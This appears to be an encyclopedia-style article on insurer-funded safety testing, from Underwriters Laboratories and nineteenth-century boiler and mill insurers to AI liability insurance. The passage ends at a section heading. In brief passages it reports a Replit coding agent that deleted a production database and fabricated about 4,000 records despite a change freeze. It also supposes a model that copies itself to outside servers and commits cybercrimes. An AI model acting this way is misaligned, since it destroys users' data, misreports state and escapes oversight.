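# Insurer-funded safety testing and certification, from Underwriters Laboratories to AI liability insurance

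## Insurance terms and the ways a safety test can be paid for

In insurer-funded safety testing, insurance companies pay to find out which buildings, machines and products are likely to cause losses. The practice developed in the United States in the nineteenth century, when boiler and factory insurers employed their own inspectors and fire insurers backed a laboratory for electrical goods. Insurers of nuclear power plants send engineers to inspect the plants. Since 2024, a few new firms have tied insurance for artificial intelligence (AI) systems to standards (written requirements), audits (checks against those requirements) and certification (a formal statement that a system met them).

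On 24 March 1894 William Merrill, an electrical engineer in Chicago, signed a report on an asbestos paper whose maker sold it as fireproof insulation. Fire insurers and some electrical manufacturers had put up money for his laboratory, which grew into Underwriters Laboratories. Merrill found that the paper would not burn but absorbed water, which ruled it out as an electrical insulator, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the organisation's authorised history.

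On 11 February 2026 ElevenLabs (2026), which sells AI voice agents (software that talks to callers in place of staff), announced that it had taken out the first insurance policy of its kind for such agents. The policy depended on a certificate called AIUC-1 from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that deals in insurance, audits and certificates for AI agents. ElevenLabs reported in a press release that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, and that customers could now insure against an agent giving a caller wrong information. Unlike in Chicago, where the money for testing came largely from those who would have to pay for a fire, here the seller of the product wanted the test because passing it made insurance available.

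### What goes into a premium

A premium is the price of an insurance policy, which the policyholder pays in advance, usually by the year. It is based mainly on the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. For example, a warehouse might have a 1 in 20 chance each year of a small fire costing $40,000 and a 1 in 200 chance of a fire that destroys $2 million of building and stock. The small fire adds $2,000 to the expected loss and the large one adds $10,000, for a total of $12,000 a year.

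An insurer that charged only the expected loss of $12,000 would soon be out of business, because it also has to pay staff and brokers and survive years with large fires. The loading is the amount it adds to the expected loss to cover costs, uncertainty, capital and profit. IRMI's *Expense Load*, an entry in a trade glossary, gives the premium as claims plus expenses plus profit loading, and counts the cost of capital among the expenses. If the warehouse owner pays $18,000, the loading is $6,000.

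Capital matters more as losses get larger. Insurers set aside reserves for the claims they expect, and regulators also make them hold capital against shocks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance whose lead author works for AIUC, describes the usual test as having enough capital to cover a loss so bad that it should come in only one year out of 200. Investors want a return on that capital whether or not the bad year arrives, and policyholders pay for it through the loading.

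Few policies cover losses in full. The deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays anything, and the policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. With a $10,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, the warehouse insurer would pay $30,000 after the small fire and $1 million after the large one. Its expected loss falls from $12,000 to $6,500, and the owner would bear the other $1 million of loss from the large fire.

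Many policies have both an aggregate limit, which caps everything the insurer pays in the policy period, and a per-claim limit, which caps what it pays for a single error. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of a technology company with a $5 million per-claim limit and a data breach that affects 100,000 customers. If the customers bring 50 lawsuits, the insurer still pays no more than $5 million in total. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from the policy, whatever its size. Older policies often neither grant nor exclude cover for AI losses by name, and insurers call the cover that may result silent coverage, as opposed to affirmative coverage, which names the risk.

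Underwriting is deciding whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. The "underwriters" in Underwriters Laboratories were fire insurers. To underwrite well, an insurer needs information about the particular building or product, and two old problems of insurance arise when it has too little.

Suppose that better wiring would cost the warehouse owner $3,000 a year and halve the chance of both fires. An owner without insurance would save $6,000 a year in expected losses, and so has good reason to rewire. An owner with full cover at a fixed premium would spend the $3,000 and get nothing back, because the saving would go to the insurer. Moral hazard is this weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. Insurers can counter it with a deductible, a lower premium for rewired buildings, an inspection, or a refusal to cover a building until the owner replaces the wiring.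 Loss control consists of inspection, advice, required safeguards and research into prevention. Trout uses the term net regulatory effect for the reduction in harm from loss control minus the increase from moral hazard. It can be negative if insurance makes policyholders careless and insurers do little about it.

Adverse selection is the tendency of higher-risk customers to buy insurance while lower-risk customers go without. Suppose one warehouse has an expected loss of $4,000 and another, with bad wiring, $20,000, but the insurer cannot tell them apart. It charges each owner the average, $12,000 before loading. The owner of the safer warehouse finds this too expensive and doesn't buy, so the insurer is left covering a $20,000 risk for $12,000. In a larger market, raising the price to cover the remaining risks drives out the next-safest customers too.

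### How insurers share large losses

Accumulation risk is the chance that one cause produces claims on many policies at once. An insurer can count on losses to average out across a thousand warehouses in a thousand towns, but if the warehouses are all in one city, they might burn in the same week. Selling more policies of the same kind makes the risk worse. A defect in one widely used AI model could affect many policyholders together in the same way.

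Insurers deal with large or correlated losses partly by passing them on. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy from other insurers, either for a whole class of business or for a single big risk. An insurance pool is a group of insurers that each take a fixed portion of a class of risk too large for any of them alone; insurers in several countries cover nuclear plants this way. A backstop is a government's promise to pay losses beyond what private insurers will cover.

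Insurers also differ in who owns them. A stock insurer belongs to outside investors, who keep the profit. A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, who benefit from a year with few losses and bear the cost of a bad one. A captive is owned by the company it insures. The National Alliance Research Academy's glossary entry *Captive Insurer* describes it as a separate legal entity subject to insurance regulation, but if the warehouse owner insures through a captive and the building burns down, the owner still bears the loss unless the captive has bought reinsurance. A group captive, which several companies own together, does move risk from one company to the others. Trout and colleagues use that term for the kind of mutual they have in mind for the largest AI companies, so the difference between a mutual and a captive can be small.

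### Losses of one's own and harm to others

First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses, such as fire damage to a warehouse and its stock. Liability insurance covers harm to others for which the policyholder is legally responsible, for example, if the fire spreads next door and the neighbour sues. Liability insurers usually pay for the legal defence as well as the damages.

One AI failure can cause both a first-party loss and a liability claim. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database and created about 4,000 fake records, despite instructions to freeze all changes. The database's owner suffered a first-party loss, and if the owner sues Replit, Replit faces a liability claim.

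Liability claims can also arrive late, sometimes decades after the harm. An occurrence-based policy covers incidents that happened during the policy period, no matter when the claim is made. A claims-made policy covers only claims made while the policy is in force or during a short extension afterward.

How much liability there is to insure depends on the law. Under negligence, a defendant owes damages only for failing to take reasonable care. One classic test, from the American judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If $3,000 of wiring would spare the neighbours $6,000 a year in expected fire damage, a building owner who did not buy it was negligent. Under strict liability, the owner pays for the neighbours' damage with or without the new wiring, and the court asks only whether the fire came from that building. Some strict liability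 regimes are also exclusive, meaning that the law directs all claims for one kind of harm at a single party and shields the others involved from suit.

Either rule is a weaker deterrent when the defendant cannot pay for the harm it causes. A firm with $5 million in assets that could do $500 million of damage can lose only $5 million, and will tend to limit its safety spending accordingly. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, a term that also covers large companies if the possible harm is large enough.

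### Who can pay for a test

The maker of a product, its insurer, its buyers or the state can pay for a safety test. The payer usually recovers the money from someone else: the maker through the product's price, the insurer through the loading in its premiums, and the state through taxes. Who can withdraw the work next year matters more to the tester than who ultimately pays.

A manufacturer wants to pass quickly and cheaply, and if it fails, it can look for an easier laboratory. A laboratory can partly remedy this by charging the same fee for a failure as for a pass, as Underwriters Laboratories did when manufacturers became its customers, but the manufacturer can still go elsewhere.

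An insurer pays claims if the test misses a danger and loses premiums if the test fails a safe product, so it has reason to want accurate results. This applies only to losses its policies cover, up to their limits. An underwriter whose pay depends on this year's sales may still prefer a lenient test, since a successor would deal with the resulting claims. Trout notes this problem but thinks insurance regulation controls it fairly well.

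Buyers have no stake in a product passing and want to know its faults. But a single buyer rarely gains enough from a thorough test to pay for it, and once the result is public, everyone else can use it for free. This pushes testers towards cheap tests or towards sharing results only with subscribers.

When the state pays for testing, the pressure on the results comes from budgets and politicians rather than from sales or premiums. Politicians may want a national industry to succeed or may fear the blame for an accident. A government can also run tests that private firms cannot. Trout and colleagues suggest that it give insurers summary scores from classified national-security tests of AI models.

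Real arrangements mix these payers. Manufacturers as well as insurers backed the 1894 laboratory. With AIUC-1, the company under test seeks the certificate, insurers rely on the result, and the certifier is itself in the insurance business. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's early investors included Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, whose AI models other companies use to build agents.

### Frontier AI developers and the harms at issue

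Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Trout and colleagues include models no more than about a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. They list ElevenLabs among a second kind of company, which builds agents on top of such models. Deployers are a third kind, such as a bank or a hospital group that uses an agent in its own business. A single failure can therefore involve three companies, each with its own insurer.

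Most of the AI losses that insurers are now considering are small. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist, and the airline had to honour it. Other everyday cases include leaked customer data and copied copyrighted text. Some recent claims are more serious, including wrongful-death suits that families brought over AI systems in 2025 and 2026.

Trout sorts AI accidents by size and by victim, and counts an accident as large above $100 million. In a product accident the victim is a customer, who chose the product and can stop buying it. In a non-product accident the victim is a third party who had no say. His example of a large product accident is a coding agent that introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread system shutdowns. His example of a large non-product accident is a model still in testing that copies itself to outside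 servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

Insurers use "catastrophic" for losses starting at some hundreds of millions of dollars, while writers on AI policy tend to keep it for far bigger events. Trout and colleagues call the bigger events "societal-scale" and set a rough threshold of $50 billion. Examples are the collapse of critical infrastructure, the loss of human control over an advanced AI system, and mass-casualty attacks with biological or other weapons that an AI model helped someone make. Attackers cannot buy insurance for their own attacks, but victims might bring claims against the model's developer. For scale, Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at over $10 trillion in 2026 dollars.

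## Why an insurer can gain from accurate testing

An insurer that can tell careful customers from careless ones can charge them different prices, and it can sometimes help the careless ones have fewer losses. Either can bring in more money than the testing costs. The dispute is over whether harm is lower than it would be if nobody had insurance, and who keeps the savings when insurers compete for the same customers.

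### One price for two kinds of factory

Write p for the yearly probability of a loss and L for its size. For a policy that covers the whole loss,

premium = p × L + loading.

Suppose a region has equal numbers of safe and unsafe factories, and a fire at any of them would cost $10 million. The chance of a fire is 1% a year at a safe factory and 5% at an unsafe one, so the expected annual losses per factory are $100,000 and $500,000. These are the fair premiums before the loading is added.

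If the insurer cannot tell safe factories from unsafe ones, adverse selection sets in. The insurer charges every factory the average price of $300,000. Suppose owners of safe factories would pay at most $150,000 to avoid a risk that could ruin them. They go uninsured, although they would pay more than it costs to insure them, and the price for the unsafe factories rises to $500,000.

Now suppose that a $10,000 inspection reliably shows which kind a factory is. If both kinds apply in equal numbers, the insurer inspects two factories for every safe one it finds. It can charge the safe factory $130,000, set aside $100,000 for expected claims and $20,000 for the two inspections, and have $10,000 left for other costs and profit. At the highest price the safe owners would accept, the insurer could spend up to $25,000 on each inspection before these policies stopped being worth selling.

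Testing is worth even more to an insurer if owners have to buy insurance, perhaps because a bank will not lend to them otherwise. Owners of safe factories then stay insured at $300,000, and the first insurer with a good test can take all of their business by charging $200,000. Its rivals keep the unsafe factories, collecting $300,000 for each one and paying out $500,000. An insurer in such a market may pay for testing mainly to avoid being left with the bad risks.

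Both kinds of inspection error cost the insurer money. If the inspection wrongly passes 10 of every 100 unsafe factories, then 10 unsafe factories pass for every 100 safe ones, and the average expected loss among factories that pass is about $136,000. The $130,000 policy then loses money before any other cost. If the inspection wrongly fails 10 of every 100 safe factories, the insurer loses those customers, who go elsewhere or drop their cover.

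An insurer can also judge a factory's safety by waiting for claims, which works well for small, frequent losses but is very slow for rare ones. A safe factory has about a 95% chance of going five years without a fire, and an unsafe one about a 77% chance. If an insurer starts out thinking a factory equally likely to be safe or unsafe, five years without a fire should raise its estimate of the chance that the factory is safe to only 55%. The fair premium would fall from $300,000 to about $279,000. After twenty years without a fire, the chance is still only 70%, whereas an inspection of the wiring can settle the question in an afternoon.

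Sorting factories by risk does not by itself make them safer. One safe and one unsafe factory have a combined expected loss of $600,000 whether or not the insurer can tell them apart. Harm falls only if owners respond to the prices. Suppose a refit costing $150,000 a year would make an unsafe factory safe. If all factories pay the same premium, the refit saves the owner nothing. If premiums depend on test results, the refit lowers the owner's premium by $400,000, which is more than it costs.

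### Claims that fall while the premium stays

The insurer can also gain from testing after the customer has paid. Suppose an unsafe factory has paid $500,000 for a year's cover, and an inspector finds a closed valve on the sprinkler system. Repairs cost $20,000 and cut the chance of a fire from 5% to 3%. Expected claims fall by $200,000 and the premium doesn't change, so the insurer gains $180,000 even if it pays for the repairs. The owner had little reason to check the valve because the factory was insured, a problem known as moral hazard.

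This argument is central to *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), an article by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue that many later writers on the subject either build on or attack. Ben-Shahar and Logue add that an insurer can win business from competitors by finding a cheap precaution, requiring it, and cutting premiums by more than the precaution costs the customer.

In the example, the gain lasts until the policy comes up for renewal, when the owner can ask for a price that reflects the repaired valve. The size of the gain depends on how much of the loss the insurer covers. With a policy limit of $2 million, the same repair would save the insurer $40,000 a year.

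### What insurers can do about risk

Ben-Shahar and Logue catalogue the ways insurers influence their customers' behaviour. The table lists those that work before a loss, with mostly American examples.

| Tool | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based prices | Safer customers pay less | Discounts, often of 20%, for cars with a hidden tracking device |
| Required safeguards | The policy depends on a precaution | Property insurers sometimes insist on stricter standards than local building rules |
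| Inspection and advice | The insurer looks for dangers and explains how to remove them | Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill is built and run |
| Refusal | The insurer declines the customer | A house that no one will insure is hard to finance with a mortgage |
| Research | Insurers pay to find out what prevents losses | Car insurers fund crash tests and publish the ratings |
| Lobbying | Insurers press governments to require a safeguard | Car insurers campaigned for compulsory airbags |

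Besides offering a discount, an insurer can consider how the tracking device benefits other car owners. Thieves cannot tell which cars carry the device, so it also deters them from stealing cars without it. A driver deciding whether to buy one ignores that benefit, but an insurer that covers many of those other cars takes it into account because it pays when they are stolen.

Insurers can also partly replace testing with investigation after a loss. An insurer can accept the answers on an application form without checking them, then investigate only the customers who make a claim. If a customer lied about something important, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. With 100 factories, half safe and half unsafe, it would expect three fires a year, and so would carry out three investigations instead of 100 inspections. The threat of losing coverage encourages owners to answer honestly,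 but it doesn't uncover problems they don't know about, such as an unnoticed wiring fault.

Ben-Shahar and Logue think prices have an advantage over government rules that apply to everyone. If a refit costs one factory $150,000 a year and another, in an awkward old building, $450,000, a rule would make both do it. If insurance instead costs $400,000 more without the refit, the first owner refits and the second pays the higher premium, which costs less overall. They compare the premium to a tax set equal to the harm an activity causes. They also point out that an insurer pays for its error if it sets the premium wrong, unlike an agency that sets the tax wrong.

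In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff divide much the same activities into seven categories. These include the wording of the contract, because excluding an activity from coverage can discourage it.

### Whether harm falls below the level without insurance

"Regulation by insurance" is the idea that insurers can do some of a regulator's work and reduce harm even after allowing for moral hazard. This is a much stronger claim than that insurers gain from testing. At the tested prices, an insured owner who makes an unsafe factory safe saves $400,000 a year in premiums, and an uninsured owner who bears the whole loss saves the same amount in expected fire damage. Perfect testing and pricing therefore give the insured owner the same incentive as the uninsured owner. Insurance can make things safer than that only if the uninsured owner's incentive or knowledge was inadequate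 to begin with.

Trout's model of the net regulatory effect builds on this point. It starts from an ideal case in which everyone is rational and well informed and pays for the harm they do, then adds the distortions that lead real firms to take too little care, or occasionally too much. These distortions determine how much insurers could improve matters, and the quality of the insurers' loss control determines how much of that improvement happens. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit if policymakers accepted his conclusions, though he states that the company did not fund the paper.

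The best-understood distortion is the judgment-proof firm. Suppose the $10 million is damage to the neighbours, for which the factory's owner is strictly liable, and the firm has only $2 million in assets. Cutting the annual chance of fire from 5% to 1% then saves the firm 4% of $2 million, or $80,000 a year, so it will not spend $150,000 on the refit. If the law requires the firm to buy full liability cover, and the insurer can observe the refit, the saving becomes $400,000 a year and the firm refits. The law has to require the cover because a firm with $2 million to lose would not choose to pay $500,000 a year to protect it.

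Trout acknowledges that safety is in effect cheap for a firm close to bankruptcy, because some of the money it spends on safety would otherwise have gone to the victims of an accident. In theory such a firm could even spend too much. The effect applies only to precautions that make accidents less likely, and it fades as accidents become rarer, so it gives little reason to expect enough precaution against rare disasters.

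Several of the other distortions he describes concern competition. Safety research costs money before it brings in any sales, and rivals can copy the results, so each firm does less of it than would be best for the industry. One firm's accident can also damage the reputation of all its competitors. An insurer that covers several of the firms has a reason to pay for research that none of them would pay for alone. Where customers cannot judge how safe a product is, an insurer that would have to pay for its failures is more believable than the seller.

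Firms may also expect the government to rescue them or their victims after a disaster, which Trout calls "charity hazard". People who run firms often treat a very small probability as zero, and managers who will be in the job for a few years have little reason to spend this year's profit on preventing an accident that may never happen. An annual premium makes the firm pay for that risk now. Trout thinks insurers handle rare risks better than most firms, because regulators test whether they could survive a very bad year and because insurers that set prices too optimistically tend to go out of business.

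Whether insurance improves safety at firms in financial trouble is more disputed. Trout discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which firms can fail because of poor sales or because accident victims sue them. Firms worried mainly about sales spend too little on safety, while those worried mainly about lawsuits may spend more than is efficient. Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance would help the struggling firms and would rather require every firm to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout replies that this rule would push more weak firms towards closing, and that their model gives insurers no way to reduce losses except by changing the premium. He claims only that insurers can set a minimum level of safety in this case, not necessarily the best level.

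Trout expects the least from insurance where the victims are customers, because firms already have a reason to avoid losing customers who learn of a danger. He expects the most where the victims are outsiders and the accident is rare and very large. His reasoning is mostly theoretical, and he does not try to estimate the size of any of these effects. His catalogue helps identify where to look for a net regulatory effect, but it cannot show that one exists in a particular market.

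### Poaching, shrinking markets and deductibles

In 2022, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz set out the main case against regulation by insurance. They accept that insurers try to limit moral hazard, but argue that most of this effort only undoes some of the extra loss that insurance itself causes, and that insurers face serious obstacles to reducing losses further.

One obstacle is that a competitor can take a customer after an insurer has paid to make it safer. Suppose new sprinklers would cost $300,000, last ten years, and cut a factory's annual chance of fire from 5% to 3%. Over ten years they would prevent $2 million in expected losses. If the insurer pays for them, it saves $200,000 in the first year. At renewal, a rival that paid nothing for the sprinklers can see them and offer cover at the new fair price of $300,000 a year. The first insurer has to match the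 offer or lose the customer, and either way it has spent $100,000 more on the sprinklers than it saved.

Poaching is less damaging when the owner pays for the sprinklers, because competition among insurers passes the saving on to the owner. The premium falls by $200,000 a year, and the owner recovers the cost in a year and a half. Poaching is most damaging for things that no single owner would buy, such as a crash test, a study of why wiring fails, or an inspection whose result anyone can read. If an insurer pays $10,000 to certify a factory and publishes the result, its rivals can use the certificate for free. Keeping the result private helps the insurer hold on to the customer for longer, but nobody else learns anything. Insurers that pay for testing have to deal with this problem.

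Insurers can share the cost of safety research. Suppose ten insurers of equal size could commission research that costs $5 million and would prevent $20 million in claims across the market. Each would save $2 million, so none would pay for it alone. If all ten join in, each pays $500,000 and saves $2 million. Any insurer that refused to contribute or dropped out would still benefit, so agreements like this are fragile. The Cato Institute article describes one example, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund entirely and which crash-tests new cars. Trout puts the share of the car insurance market behind it at 80%, and thinks insurers there found it easier to cooperate than hundreds of millions of drivers would have. He also calls such cooperation the exception.

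Free-riding is less of a problem in a market with few insurers. In the example, an insurer with 30% of the market would save $6 million from the $5 million study, so it would pay for the study alone. Trout cites research in which monopoly insurers spent more on prevention, and points to the company that has a monopoly on some compulsory cover for American nuclear plants. But a monopolist can overcharge, and under a negligence rule it may have a reason to hold safety back. Courts often decide whether a firm was careful by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If one insurer covers the whole industry and pays to develop a better safeguard, customers that do not adopt it look negligent, and the insurer pays the claims against them. Trout thinks strict liability fits better with insurer-led prevention, since the owner pays for the damage whatever the rest of the industry does.

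Another objection is that safer customers need less insurance. If the loading is 20% of the expected loss, it comes to $100,000 on an unsafe factory but only $20,000 on a safe one. An insurance industry that made every factory safe would lose most of its income, and some owners might decide that a 1% risk was not worth insuring. Some writers even suspect insurers of deliberately keeping risks high, though Trout notes that others dispute this.

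Ben-Shahar and Logue answer that cheaper cover attracts new buyers. Whether it attracts enough for the insurer to gain depends on the market, and they don't show that it will. Trout adds that insurers can profit while losses are falling, provided the fall is predictable, because premiums based on past claims will be higher than the claims that follow, though this gain ends when losses stop falling.

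Compulsory insurance addresses the risk that customers will drop their cover once they become safer, and it brings safe factories back into the market. Customers can still move to a rival insurer, so it answers the objection about shrinking markets much better than the one about poaching. It can also be unfair. In some markets, cautious people buy insurance and overconfident people go without. Trout notes that a mandate in such a market may mostly move money from careful buyers to careless ones, and that nobody has established whether firms behave this way.

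Economics textbooks discuss the deductible more than any other tool, but Abraham and Schwarcz argue that a higher deductible is simply less insurance. If the factory has a $2 million deductible, its owner saves 4% of $2 million, or $80,000 a year, by making it safe. With a $10 million deductible the saving is $400,000, but then the policy pays nothing. Trout replies that incentives do not rise in proportion to the deductible, because small charges and inconveniences can change behavior by more than their size suggests. He cites an American health insurance experiment as evidence. This is a fair point about how much care a modest deductible can restore. But the objection still holds for overall harm, because a deductible cannot give an owner a stronger financial reason to be careful than having no insurance would. To reduce harm below the level expected without insurance, insurers have to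 supply something the owner lacked, such as knowledge, research, or a bill for damage the owner would otherwise not have had to pay for.

### When an insurer will pay for safety

These points can be put into one rough formula. Let q be the share of the loss that the policy covers, d the fall in the yearly probability of a loss, n the number of years before the saving passes to the customer or to a rival, and C the cost of the test or precaution. An insurer acting alone gains if

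q × d × L × n > C.

With full cover and one year before renewal, the insurer's expected saving from the sprinklers is $200,000 and their cost is $300,000, so it does not pay for them. It would pay if it could keep the customer at the old price for two years. With a policy limit of $2 million, it would need to keep the saving for eight years to justify paying. Everyone affected by the fire would together gain $2 million over the life of the sprinklers, so many precautions are worth taking even though no single insurer will fund them.

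Each term depends on the kind of insurance. A $10,000 inspection makes sense for a factory with $10 million at stake but not for a corner shop with $100,000. Trout reports, from conversations with insurers, that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. When insurers compete hard for customers, n gets shorter, and an underwriter who insists on an inspection may lose the sale to one who does not. Mutual insurers can wait longer for the savings, because the policyholders who receive them also own the company.

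The test also has to measure something that stays true for the length of the policy. A factory inspected in the spring will usually have the same walls and wiring in the autumn. Trout points out that when technology or attackers change quickly, as in cyber insurance, insurers struggle to predict which precautions will save more than they cost. And reducing harm has to be the cheapest way to reduce claims. This is not always true in liability insurance, where a good lawyer can also bring claims down.

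## Insurers that inspect their own policyholders: Factory Mutual and Hartford Steam Boiler

Two American insurers have been sending their own inspectors to customers' property since the nineteenth century. The Factory Mutual companies, now a single insurer called FM, began in 1835 by insuring New England textile mills against fire. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began in 1866 by insuring boilers against explosion.

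### Mill owners who insured one another

Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, altered it to make a bad fire less likely and asked his insurance company for a lower premium, but the company refused. According to FM's *Our history*, he then recruited other mill owners who had taken similar care, and together they formed the Manufacturers Mutual Fire Insurance Company, which would accept only "good risk" factories. The Rhode Island Department of Business Regulation's *Report on Examination* (2024) lists it among the older insurers from whose charters the present company descends.

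Allen's factory was safe, but he had to pay the average price for insurance. Stock insurers of the time insured buildings as they were, issued standard policies and showed little interest in preventing fires, according to Schneiberg's (2002) study of American fire mutuals, *Organizational Heterogeneity and the Production of New Forms*.

A member of the mutual paid a premium in advance and, at the end of the term, got back its share of what was left after fire losses and running costs. Suppose 20 mills pay $1,000 each, and the year's fires and expenses come to $12,000. Each mill gets $400 back. Refunds grow as the mills become safer, and no outside investor takes a share.

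By 1836 the company was offering lower premiums to factories around Providence that it judged low-risk, according to Hagley, a museum and library of business history. A second company had formed in Rhode Island by 1848 and one in Boston by 1850. The companies later worked together as the Associated Factory Mutuals.

Manufacturers Mutual's executives did the first inspections themselves, and full-time engineers took over as membership grew, according to the biographical article *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*. The Insurance Hall of Fame's *Zachariah Allen* adds that the firm inspected every plant once a year and required members to have all the fire protection then available. Underwriters also worked from maps. The Henry Ford's *Manufacturers Mutual Fire Insurance Company Records* include drawings of factories in 35 states and Canada, which gave underwriters a detailed description of each plant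 and its operations.

The engineers also worked to make mills safer. Schneiberg credits the mutuals with getting rid of mansard roofs (steep roofs with an attic inside), redesigning the posts that hold up floors and changing factory layouts. They also promoted the automatic sprinkler after its introduction in 1874. What the inspectors learned about the causes of fires led the companies to open the Factory Mutual Laboratories in 1886 to test sprinklers and other fire-protection equipment. This work led to product approval, a service for manufacturers in which FM tests their equipment and lets products that pass carry the "FM Approved" mark.

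### How much of the low price came from prevention

Mutuals could sell fire insurance for 25% to 75% less than stock companies charged, according to Schneiberg. This range covers small farmers' and merchants' mutuals as well as the factory ones. At least two things besides inspections contributed to the gap, so it does not measure the value of the inspections alone.

One is selection. In the earlier example of safe and unsafe factories, an insurer that admitted only the safe ones could charge $100,000 before loading instead of $300,000, or 67% less, without preventing any fires. The other is that mutuals saved on agents' commissions and competed with stock companies that often fixed their prices together.

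Selection and prevention are hard to separate here because a mill owner who wanted to join might have to improve the mill first, in which case the entry rule itself prevented fires. The better evidence for prevention is that the mutuals spread methods few mills had used before, and that their competitors copied them. Schneiberg quotes an observer from 1910 who thought the stock companies had been "largely driven into" fire prevention by the mutuals' example. The evidence lacks a comparison of fire losses at similar mills inside and outside the mutuals. FM claims "dramatically fewer losses" for its early members but gives no figures.

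### What a boiler inspector looked for

In the 1850s a steam boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days, according to Hartford Steam Boiler, now called HSB. In 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,800 people. Many factory owners thought of explosions as acts of God and expected to lose a worker or two.

In 1857 several young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, formed a discussion group called the Polytechnic Club. They reasoned that boilers would be safer if someone competent inspected them, and that insurance would give owners a reason to allow inspections. Insurance would also help ensure that the inspections were careful, since careless ones would cost the insurer money. Members of the club helped found Hartford Steam Boiler in 1866.

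In England, boiler inspection had come before boiler insurance. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for actuaries from about 1916, traces the business to a Manchester association that steam users formed in 1855, after a disastrous explosion the year before. The association inspected boilers but did not cover losses. A second English company added an insurance policy in 1859.

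The inspector examined the outside of the boiler and its fittings, the inside if the owner had shut the boiler down and drained it, and sometimes filled it with water under pressure to see whether it held. Water under pressure stores far less energy than steam, so a weak boiler can fail this test without exploding.

In January 1871 Hartford's inspectors made 522 visits and examined 1,030 boilers, 853 externally and 363 internally, and tested 106 with water pressure. These figures come from a company report that HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023) reprints from *Scientific American*. The inspectors found 431 defects, called 163 of them dangerous and condemned two boilers. Of 47 fractures, they judged 25 dangerous.

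The owner received a short written report. One that Hartford Steam Boiler (1907) sent to the city of Fort Worth, Texas, covers two boilers that inspector T. P. Ware had examined eight days earlier. Inside, he found sound bracing, no scale (the mineral crust that hard water leaves), no corrosion and no sign of distress in the seams. Outside, he found no leaks, and the fittings worked. The report describes only the boilers' condition on the day of the visit; the insurer's promise about the future was in the insurance policy.

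In *Boiler and Machinery Insurance*, a 1942 paper for actuaries, Smith describes what a standard policy covered at the time. For a steel boiler, an accident meant a sudden tearing apart under pressure or the sudden collapse of a furnace or flue. The policy paid for damage to the owner's property and other people's, and for legal defence. It did not pay for fire or lost production, though owners could insure lost production separately.

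An unusual clause let any representative of the insurer who found a dangerous condition suspend the cover at once by written notice, with the owner refunded the premium for the period of suspension. Strictly, this only let the insurer stop covering a dangerous boiler, although Smith writes that it let the insurer stop the boiler from running. An owner willing to go uninsured could keep running it unless the law forbade it or a lender or the neighbours objected.

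### Where the boiler premium went

Hartford's founders charged between 1% and 1.5% of the sum insured each year, with a minimum of $30. Fitch gives the example of a plant with two boilers insured for $750 each and machinery and buildings insured for $2,500. At a steam pressure of 80 pounds, the owner paid 1% of the $4,000 total, or $40 a year. At higher pressures, the premium could rise to $60.

This method worked badly once policies grew, because the cost of inspecting a boiler doesn't depend on how much insurance the owner buys. Fitch proposes a formula that separates the two:

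premium = 25N + L + 2M + 0.10 × N × M

N is the number of boilers, M is the cover in thousands of dollars, and L is an adjustment for districts where inspectors travel further. The first two terms pay for inspection, sales commission and administration, and the other two pay for claims. For two boilers and $20,000 of cover, the premium is $50 + $40 + $4 = $94, plus the district adjustment. More than half of the $94 goes on inspection and overheads.

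Fitch reports that inspection took about half of all premium income. Smith gives a more detailed breakdown of where the premium went from 1937 to 1941, covering the stock companies licensed in New York that sold this insurance across the country.

| Share of premium, 1937–41 | Boilers | Other machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 41.3% | 18.1% |
| Claims | 12.3% | 27.2% |
| Selling the policies | 30.3% | 28.6% |
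| Administration, claims handling and taxes | 17.4% | 19.1% |
| Profit | −1.3% | 7.0% |

Boiler insurers spent more than three times as much on inspection as on claims. For inspection to pay for itself through lower claims alone, it would have had to cut claims from about 54% of premiums to 12%. It may have done so, but the insurers didn't need savings that large, because owners were paying for the inspections as a service. An explosion could kill workers and close the factory for months, and the policy might cover little of the owner's loss. Fitch likewise writes that a manufacturer is better off if an explosion is prevented than if the insurer pays for it.

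Some firms buy insurance partly for the engineers who come with it, which Trout calls the "specialization effect." He distinguishes this from the disputed claim that insurance reduces harm overall. The two effects probably overlapped in boiler insurance, since a small factory in 1870 was unlikely to have anyone who could assess a cracked boiler plate.

Poaching was also less of a problem than it is with sprinklers, because boilers deteriorate with use. In 1915 Hartford's inspectors found 42,673 cases of scale stuck to the metal and 17,843 of internal corrosion, and an inspection from a few years earlier would have been little help in finding them. Hartford also had time to build up its inspection staff, since it had no American competitor until 1883, although thirteen companies sold boiler insurance by the time Fitch was writing. In 1942 the standard rates still assumed a three-year policy,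 which gave the insurer longer to benefit from a repair.

### Whether insured boilers exploded less

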